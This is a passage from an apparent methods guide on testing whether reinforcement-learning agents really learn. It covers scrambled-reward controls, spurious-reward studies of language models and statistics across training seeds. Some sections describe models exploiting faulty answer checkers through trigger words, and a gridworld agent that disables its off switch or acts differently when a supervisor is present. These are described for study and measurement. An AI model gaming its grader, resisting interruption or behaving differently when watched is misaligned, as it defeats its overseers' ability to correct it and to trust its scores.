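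The scrambled-reward control measures how much improvement these side effects can produce. The researcher repeats the run with the same algorithm, exploration schedule and spread of rewards, but breaks the link between the agent's actions and the rewards it receives. If the scrambled runs improve as much as the original ones, the information in the reward did not cause the improvement.

### Three ways to scramble a reward

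A researcher can replace each reward with a random draw (coin flips), swap the real rewards around within a batch (shuffling), or give the agent the rewards that another agent earned at the same point in an earlier run (replay).

| Control | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | The average and spread of the rewards, if the researcher matches them | Rewards no longer change as training goes on |
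| Shuffling | The exact set of rewards in each batch | Part of the link between action and reward can survive |
| Replay | The rise in rewards over a successful run | The training log shows the other agent's success |

In the null version of the choice task, every reward comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

Rewards have to be shuffled across episodes. Shuffling them within an episode leaves its return unchanged, so an algorithm that learns from whole returns is unaffected. An agent that takes A at 15 of the 20 steps would still have an average return of 11. Even when rewards are shuffled across a batch of n steps, each has a 1/n chance of landing back on its own step, which leaves A with an average reward lead of 0.2/n. With 500 steps the lead is only 0.0004, and subtracting the batch's average reward removes it.

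Replay is the closest match to a successful run, because the rewards grow over time as they did for the agent that earned them. But if an agent in the choice task acts at random and receives the rewards of one that learned to take A, its logged reward rises from 10 to 12. Its actual performance must therefore be measured in evaluation episodes that use the true reward.

A randomly initialised agent should show no average improvement under any of these controls. In a policy-gradient method, the average update is proportional to the average of (G − b) × ∇ log π. When the reward is independent of the action, this equals the average of (G − b) times the average of ∇ log π, and the second average is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1.

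Individual runs still drift in the null version. With the one-weight policy and step size used earlier, θ is typically about 1.4 from its starting point after 50 episodes, and the agent picks one of the actions about 80% of the time. If that action is A, the agent averages about 11.2 on the real rewards, more than halfway from random to perfect play. If it is B, the agent averages about 8.8. A single scrambled run therefore can't serve as a control, although the average over many runs stays at 10.

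As the earlier examples showed, Q-values can climb and gradient norms can stay above zero even when there is nothing to learn. Plotting both curves from a run with scrambled rewards beside those from the real run shows how much of each depends on the information in the reward.

### Noise that slows learning and noise that misleads

Scrambling a reward removes all its information, but most faulty reward functions lose only part of it. The effect of these faulty rewards depends on whether their errors are related to the agent's actions.

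The noise in the choice task has a mean of zero whichever action the agent takes, so it averages out. Doubling its standard deviation would leave A ahead by 0.2, but the agent would need about four times as many samples to detect the difference. If a bug adds 0.3 to the reward whenever the agent takes B, then B appears to earn 0.7 while A still earns 0.6, so with more training the agent takes B more often, until it takes B every time. The logged return rises from 13 to 14 while the real return falls from 10 to 8.

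A similar distinction applies to language models trained on maths or programming problems, which typically receive a reward of 1 if a checking program accepts their answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the checker accepts a share f₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share f₋ of right ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the average reward for right answers exceeds that for wrong ones by

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

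A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has J = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. In theory, learning speed is proportional to J, so learning stops at J = 0, as with coin-flip rewards, and goes backwards when J is negative. The relationship is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of answers without also dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review mentioned earlier, covers 58 studies of faulty checkers. It separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer such as its format, and uses this relationship to interpret the effects of the random errors.

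The review concludes that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. In one experiment it covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome. Random errors can also lower the final score when the amount of training is fixed.

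Grading errors do far more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In one controlled arithmetic task, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker but fell to 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model gained too little from using it. In another study, a language model judged the answers, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

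A scrambled-reward control can't detect a model that exploits its checker. Such a model will beat the scrambled runs on the logged reward, because the reward did cause the change. Detecting the exploit takes a second measure of success that isn't used in training. In one study in the review, the training problems were programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Training reward rose by 8.37 points because of the faulty tests, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20.

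### Language models that improve on random rewards

A pretrained language model's score can rise even when its rewards are scrambled, because the model already has many skills that it may use inconsistently, and training on random rewards can bring them out. A freshly initialised network has few skills to bring out.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500. They trained it for 300 steps with each of five rewards:

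| An answer earned a reward of 1 if | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| It was correct | +29.1 |
| It matched the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| It matched a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | +21.4 |
| It contained a boxed expression | +13.8 |

The model also gained 15 to 20 points when the coin was biased, with the chance of a reward set to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. With 16 answers per problem, a chance of 0.001 leaves 98% of groups with no reward, so they contribute nothing to the update. When the chance was zero, the score didn't change, which confirms that the gain needed some variation in the rewards.

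Random rewards did little for the OLMo2 and Llama families or made them worse. The result also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Four explanations for the gains

GRPO inherits clipping from PPO, which limits how much one update can change the policy. Under a common setting, the gradient for a rewarded token (a word or part of one) becomes zero once its probability has risen by 20%. A token's probability can therefore rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues suggest that this difference strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

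In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that tendency was to write Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those two rates had stayed fixed, the extra code would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the actual gain. A prompt that made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same prompt cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

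Random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement when the clipping was removed in three different ways, though results without clipping varied widely between seeds. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which are designed to follow the true policy gradient, kept the model's score flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower the score substantially, and GRPO improved the model with one seed and harmed it with another. They also tried a two-action problem with equal average rewards, much like the null version of the choice task. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not.

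Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. The accumulated effect of a steady bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would match that of the noise after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, roughly the length of the original runs. Their experiments are better evidence. Removing the clipping often improved the model's score, and keeping it sometimes led to a decline, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

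*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had already seen the MATH-500 questions by giving them the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced any problems from a test released after Qwen2.5. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

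They also found that the starting score was too low. Shao and colleagues had used the chat format that Qwen's developers recommend, but before reinforcement learning the model did far better without it. Much of the apparent gain only raised the model to a score it could already reach with a plainer prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same objection to several papers, after comparing their reported starting scores with official releases and standardised evaluations. For a pretrained model, the reference policy should therefore be the model before reinforcement learning, with the best prompt available.

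Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the answers of MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the problem texts. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. Copying the trained model's internal activity into the original model recovered much of the improvement up to layer 20, and much less from layer 21 on. The researchers could raise or lower the model's performance on leaked questions by strengthening or weakening particular units. However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so part of the analysis assumes what it sets out to show.

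Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to models that are already strong. If n of G answers to a problem are right, correct rewards would give the right answers a combined learning signal of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards lose all of it on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right, 3 when 12 are right and 0.9 when 15 are right. But the formula is symmetric, so the loss is also 0.9 when only 1 is right. They add that in strong models, more of the damage comes from right answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that are rewarded. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve, since the average signal in favour of right answers is zero at any starting accuracy.

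Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded at about step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve comparably, so leaked questions alone are not enough to produce a gain. The Llama result doesn't show that leaks are unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama model and the one it imitated show signs of having seen MATH-500.

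Mao and colleagues, whose experiment with random text in place of questions appeared earlier, provide the best evidence that improvement can come from ability the model already had. In a second experiment, they took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon after its developers switched to more carefully chosen, task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned random rewards to the answers, then trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination. Within each set, both versions trained on the same answers and rewards, so any difference between them must come from the model.

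| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set, and one of its runs reached 80% after training on answers from a model that was nearly always wrong. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on the share of right answers in the training data, so it can't account for this difference. Leaked test questions can't account for it either, because the problems were newly generated.

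The random-text experiment shows that the prompt matters as well. The instruction that made the difference told the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, but gave it no problem to solve. Random updates could then strengthen the habit of answering in that way. Mao and colleagues accept that the gain may be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

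They also prove that random rewards can't pass on information about which answers are right. Two runs with the same random numbers but different answer keys produce the same answers, rewards and updates at every step, because neither key affects the rewards. But the proof covers each run separately, and choosing the best run requires the answer key. The 80% is the best of 16 runs, and the average gain in that row was 4.5 points.

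The average change under random rewards also varied widely across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from late in its training. It ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three versions. This variation helps to reconcile the results with those of Wu and colleagues, who saw no reliable gain on clean arithmetic. As in the choice task, random updates move some runs towards a good policy, and a pretrained model may already be close to a much better one.

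No single explanation covers all the evidence. Leaked questions and a poor prompt account well for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and existing ability accounts best for the gains on new arithmetic problems. The role of clipping is still unclear because the experiments on it conflict and results vary between seeds.

### What the controls leave of the original claim

The first two of the four claims in "it is learning" hold for Qwen's random-reward runs, because the model's weights and its way of answering both changed. The third claim, that the policy beats one that has learned nothing, is doubtful when the comparison is with the untrained model given a better prompt. The fourth claim, that the reward caused the improvement, is false for these runs because the rewards contained no information that could have caused it.

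The run with correct rewards improved by 29.1 points, but this was only 7.7 points more than the run with random rewards, so only the 7.7 points count as evidence for the fourth claim. Even that figure is only a rough estimate of what the reward taught the model, because the two kinds of training may improve it in different ways. Shao and colleagues found that under correct rewards the model's use of code rose and then fell, while its reasoning in ordinary language improved.

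Other experiments support the fourth claim much more strongly. When Mao and colleagues trained the version of OLMo-2 from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its arithmetic score by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on new arithmetic problems only when the rewards were correct.

This problem is more common with some models than others. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The checks it recommends include training with random rewards and with format rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on questions written after the models' training data ended. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

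### Testing for a specific behaviour

Sometimes the claim is that an agent has learned a particular behavior, such as disabling its off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of this. An agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the 100-step episode. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

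Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route via the button takes 16. The direct route returns 40 if the agent gets through and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −30. Pressing the button guarantees a return of 34. The researchers would prefer an agent that ignores the button, but they deliberately gave the agent a reward that favours pressing it.

An agent that often presses the button might still have learned nothing about interruptions. A random agent wandering a small grid for up to 100 steps will step on the button fairly often by accident, so the researcher first measures its press rate. The more important comparison is with an agent trained without the incentive. The researcher trains this agent with the chance of interruption set to zero and everything else unchanged, including the button, so pressing it loses 6 points and gains nothing. Both trained agents then take the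 same test with interruptions switched on, and the researcher counts only presses made before the agent reaches the interruption tile. The rates below are made up.

| Random agent | Trained without interruptions | Trained with interruptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 95% | The incentive taught the agent to press the button |
| 40% | 3% | 30% | The incentive encouraged pressing, although the rate is below random |
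| 40% | 95% | 95% | Something else leads both agents to the button |
| 40% | 3% | 4% | The agent did not learn to press it |

The fairer baseline is 3%, because a trained agent walks more directly than a random one and visits fewer tiles by accident. If we compared the second row only with the random agent, it would look like evidence against the behaviour.

A sharper test is to vary the incentive by training agents at several values of q, the chance of interruption. The direct route has an average return of 40 − 140q. When q exceeds about 4%, this falls below the 34 earned by pressing the button. The agents in the study discounted future rewards with γ = 0.99, which raises the threshold to about 8%. If agents begin to press the button near the predicted threshold, the behaviour is unlikely to be an accidental habit.

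Another environment in the same collection has a built-in control. A tile offers a shortcut, but the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. A random agent uses the shortcut equally often with and without the supervisor, so a large difference between the two rates shows that an agent's behaviour depends on the supervisor.

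The rates can show that training produced a behaviour, but not what the agent learned. Research on goal misgeneralisation distinguishes agents that lose their skills in unfamiliar situations from agents that keep their skills but use them to pursue a goal their designers did not intend. The off-switch agent could have learned to avoid interruptions, to visit buttons, or to follow a fixed path that happens to cross a button. All three would produce the same behaviour on the training grid.

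Changing the grid separates them:

- **Move the button.** An agent that walks to the old location has learned a path. One that goes to the new location has learned something about the button.
- **Remove the interruption tile but keep the button.** An agent that still takes the detour is pursuing the button for its own sake, although pressing it no longer raises the return.
- **Measure how well the agent does everything else.** Reaching the goal in close to the fewest possible steps is evidence of competence. If the agent bumps into walls or runs out of time, its button presses say little about any goal.

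The same collection includes an example of how incompetence could arise. An agent learns to cross a lava lake on a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. If the agent walks into the lava, it is probably repeating its old route, so the fall is not evidence that it was seeking lava.

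## Deciding from several training runs

Two runs of the same code can differ as much as a trained run and its control, so it takes several runs of each to decide whether a gap between the trained and control runs is real.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an agent, which one run produces, from an algorithm, which is the procedure that produces agents. It compares an agent to a single lab rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a hundred times measures only that rat. Similarly, thousands of test episodes from one run give a precise average for that agent and can establish that it beats random play, but they can't be used to predict how an agent trained with another seed will perform, because each run starts from different weights and then collects different data.

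Suppose a researcher trains R runs and scores each on E episodes. The standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_run² / R + σ_episode² / (R × E))

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the agents' true average returns and σ_episode is the noise in one episode. In the choice task, σ_episode² is about 20. If σ_run is 1, one run with 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 1.01, and ten runs with 100 episodes each have one of 0.35. Extra episodes can never bring the single run's error below 1. Pooling the ten runs and treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would give 0.14, less than half the real error.

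In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) ran 100 episodes with each of ten agents per algorithm and game. PPO averaged 209.3 on Breakout with a standard error of 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, another algorithm's scores had two peaks, and scores near its average of 2,425 were among the rarest. In one set of agents, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, so sampling only a few episodes from each would have made the seeds look different. Each run needs enough episodes, but extra episodes can't make up for having too few runs.

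### Ten identical runs in two groups

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) report the same p-value for HalfCheetah and p = 0.18 for the same experiment on Hopper.

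The p-value exaggerates how unusual the split was. There are only 252 ways to split ten runs into two labelled groups of five, so the most lopsided split and its mirror image together have a probability of 2/252, or 0.8%. But the experiment shows that a clear gap can appear between two five-run curves when only the seeds differ. A plot with three runs per curve is even less reliable. Shaded bands often don't help, since a band of one standard error either side of a five-run average contains the true average only about 63% of the time.

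One split can't show how often this happens. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured the rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions, and testing for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, a t-test found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10% of the time. A proper test on final scores is therefore much safer than judging curves by eye, though with so few runs it misses many real differences.

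### Pairing each run with a control

A test of learning needs a control run for every trained run. Depending on the claim, the control is a frozen copy of the agent, a random policy or an agent trained on scrambled rewards. Before training starts, the researcher fixes the number of runs, the training step at which to score them, the number of test episodes and the exploration rate. Adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate.

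Each pair of runs should share as much randomness as possible. If both runs use seed 0 for everything, they may still diverge immediately. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two networks of different sizes, which draw different numbers of random values when they initialise, so the environment then starts in different states. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment avoids this. When Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo-2 versions, the runs in each pair shared answers and rewards, and also started with the same initial values for the weights being trained.

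Pairing helps only if the shared randomness makes the two scores positively correlated. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ, their difference has a variance of 2 − 2ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of 0 doesn't change it.

The made-up scores below come from five pairs in the choice task, each scored on 500 test episodes.

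| Pair | Trained on real rewards | Trained on scrambled rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | 11.58 | 10.20 | 1.38 |

### Testing the differences

If the information in the reward made no difference, the two runs in a pair would be interchangeable, and a difference of −3.3 would be as likely as 3.3. A sign-flip permutation test therefore treats all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of plus and minus signs on the five differences as equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose total is at least as large as the observed total, 6.9. Two patterns qualify, the observed one and the one in which all five differences are positive, which totals 7.7. So p = 2/32 = 0.0625, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

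The smallest possible one-sided p-value depends only on the number of pairs. It is 1/16 (0.0625) with four pairs, 1/32 (0.031) with five and 1/1024 (0.001) with ten, so four pairs can never reach the 5% level, however large the differences. A two-sided test doubles these values, so it needs at least six pairs.

The test can mislead when the differences are skewed. If training raises the return by 0.2 in 90% of runs and lowers it by 1.8 in the other 10%, the average effect is zero. But all five differences will be positive in 59% of experiments (0.9⁵), and the test will then give p = 0.031.

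A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. Here that is 1.38/0.655 = 2.1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.051. With only three pairs, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 1/8. The t-test can give much smaller ones because it assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which three values can't confirm.

A bootstrap draws five differences at random from the five observed, with replacement, averages them and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages runs from 0.3 to 2.6. This interval excludes zero, which indicates an improvement, while the other two tests fall just short of significance. But the interval is too narrow, because five values rarely include the extremes of the full range.

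Researchers disagree about which method to use. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test, which compares two groups without assuming they have equal spreads, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, and checking the distribution to see whether a t-test would be valid. But its own example shows that the bootstrap can mislead when there are few runs. About 5% of deep Q-learning runs on a small navigation task failed badly, so a sample of ten runs had about a 60% chance of containing no failures. Most of the intervals calculated from one such sample excluded the true average. On that task, about 20 runs were enough for the bootstrap to work, and 30 for an accurate average.

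When the control is a scrambled-reward run, the sign-flip test needs no assumption about how each run's scores are distributed, so it is a reasonable default for a single task with five to ten pairs. It should be reported with an interval, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

Running several tests calls for a stricter threshold on each. A researcher who compares an agent with three controls on four tasks runs 12 tests, and if they are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042 here. A one-sided sign-flip test then needs at least eight pairs, because the smallest p-value it can give with eight is 1/256, or about 0.0039.

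### How many runs to plan

A power analysis estimates the number of runs that would detect a difference of a given size, typically 80% of the time. Colas and colleagues worked through one on HalfCheetah with two versions of DDPG, which added exploration noise either to the actions or to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The number of runs needed for each version, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

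(1341² + 990²) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (4905 − 3523)² ≈ 9

In the formula, 1.645 comes from the false-positive rate and 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes the standard deviations are known, but they are estimates, and allowing for that raises the required number of runs to 10 of each version. With only five of each, the test would have missed a difference of this size 51% of the time. The researchers then ran ten of each, and Welch's t-test gave p = 0.0037.

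The differences for the five pairs in the choice task have a standard deviation of 1.47, so the same calculation gives about nine pairs. The original five can serve as the pilot, with nine new pairs for the test.

Small pilot studies often lead researchers to plan too few runs. A standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an error that large cut the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. Colas and colleagues suggest using at least 20 runs in the pilot, then more runs in the final experiment than the formula recommends.

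A gain half as large takes roughly four times as many training runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The guide notes that almost nobody runs that many.

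### How many runs researchers report

The papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 mostly reported three to five runs. Papers from 2026 vary widely, and the number seems to depend largely on cost:

- *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a language model with 35 billion weights three times with each of two methods.
- Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, used ten runs per method on simulated robots.
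- *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used between 8 and 24, with paired seeds.
- *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 paired seeds on small tasks.

Three runs can be enough when the gap is very large. In *MLToolBench*, the new method succeeded on 68.7% of tasks similar to its training tasks, compared with 47.9% for the alternative, and neither varied by more than about 1 point between seeds. The researchers scored the final checkpoint of every run and did not choose among seeds. But all the runs started from the same partly trained model, so the variation between seeds does not include any differences from earlier training.

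Tomilin and colleagues chose ten runs after measuring how uncertainty shrinks with more runs. They ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the average score. This percentage fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and then more slowly. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow band around a three-run curve may therefore reflect chance agreement.

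The number of runs also limits how precisely we can estimate the chance that a new seed will succeed. If all 50 seeds succeed, a 95% interval for that chance runs from 92.9% to 100%, while the same formula gives 57% to 100% if five out of five succeed.

### Combining runs across tasks

Researchers often summarise an algorithm's results on many games with one number, such as the median score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. The median score across games varied so much that a reliable estimate needed about 50 to 100 runs per game, while most published results on this benchmark used three or five.

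"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 4.7 have a median of 0.4 and a mean of 1.0, more than half of which comes from the last score. Their interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0)/4 = 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the last score were 47. Detecting a given improvement also takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

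Agarwal and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of an aggregate score with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task. On their 26 games, this gave good confidence intervals with as few as ten runs per game. That is 260 scores in total, so the result doesn't contradict the warning about small samples. They caution that the bootstrap is less useful for a few runs on one task.

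The interquartile mean can hide failed runs when it is used to judge whether an algorithm learns a single task. If six of eight runs in the choice task reach 12 and two get stuck at 8, the mean is 11 but the interquartile mean is a perfect 12. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection after reporting rare, catastrophic failures of deep Q-learning on nearly every task tested. It describes the interquartile mean as most useful across collections of tasks, where very easy and nearly impossible games would otherwise distort the average.

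### Runs and settings left out of the report

No test is valid if the researcher chooses which runs to include after seeing the scores. Suppose the reward has no effect, and someone trains 30 pairs and reports the five with the largest differences. All five differences will be positive unless the trained run scores higher in fewer than five of the 30 pairs, which happens about three times in 100,000. The sign-flip test will therefore give p = 1/32 almost every time.

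Henderson and colleagues list papers that reported only their best two, three or five runs, and Islam and colleagues found public code that searched for the best seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports an attempt to reproduce the HalfCheetah results for SAC, a widely used algorithm. The original results came from five runs. Thirty new runs gave a lower average and a wider spread. Adding 10,000 random steps at the start, which the original paper did not mention, brought the average into line with the published one. Plotting only the best five of the 30 runs gave the closest match to the published curves. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected seeds, but it shows how much selection can change a plot.

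Dropping runs that crashed or diverged has the same effect, because failures are part of how the algorithm performs.

Tuning can bias a comparison even when the report includes every final run. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings with three runs each, and every setting has a true average return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The best-scoring setting will average about 11.1 by luck. The remedy is to score that setting again with new seeds, much as the best checkpoint should be scored again. The guide recommends this approach as a starting point, although the approach may still miss the best setting and ignores the uncertainty in the choice.

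The control needs the same tuning effort as the trained agent. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend months tuning it, while the control may get default settings meant for another task. In the guide's example, an untuned deep Q-learning agent did much worse than a "new" method on a lunar-landing task, but improved greatly after retuning. Trying the same number of settings for both methods reduces this bias.

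### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough information to repeat the comparison and to see what the researcher left out. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can apply a different test. The table lists the minimum to report, filled in for the made-up experiment above.

| Item | Choice-task example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Information in the reward raises this algorithm's return |
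| Task and scoring | 20 steps, unclipped rewards, 500 new test episodes per run, ε = 0 |
| Scoring point, fixed in advance | The final weights after 2,000 training episodes |
| Reference scores | Random play 10, best constant action 12 |
| Control | Same algorithm and settings, scrambled rewards, paired seeds |
| Runs started, finished and reported | 5 pairs, 5 pairs, 5 pairs |
| Score of every run | The ten scores in the table of pairs |
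| Size of the effect | 1.38, with a 95% t-interval from −0.4 to 3.2 |
| Test | One-sided sign-flip test, p = 0.0625 |
| Tuning | Three step sizes for each arm, chosen on separate seeds |
| Materials | Code, seeds, software versions and logs for every run |
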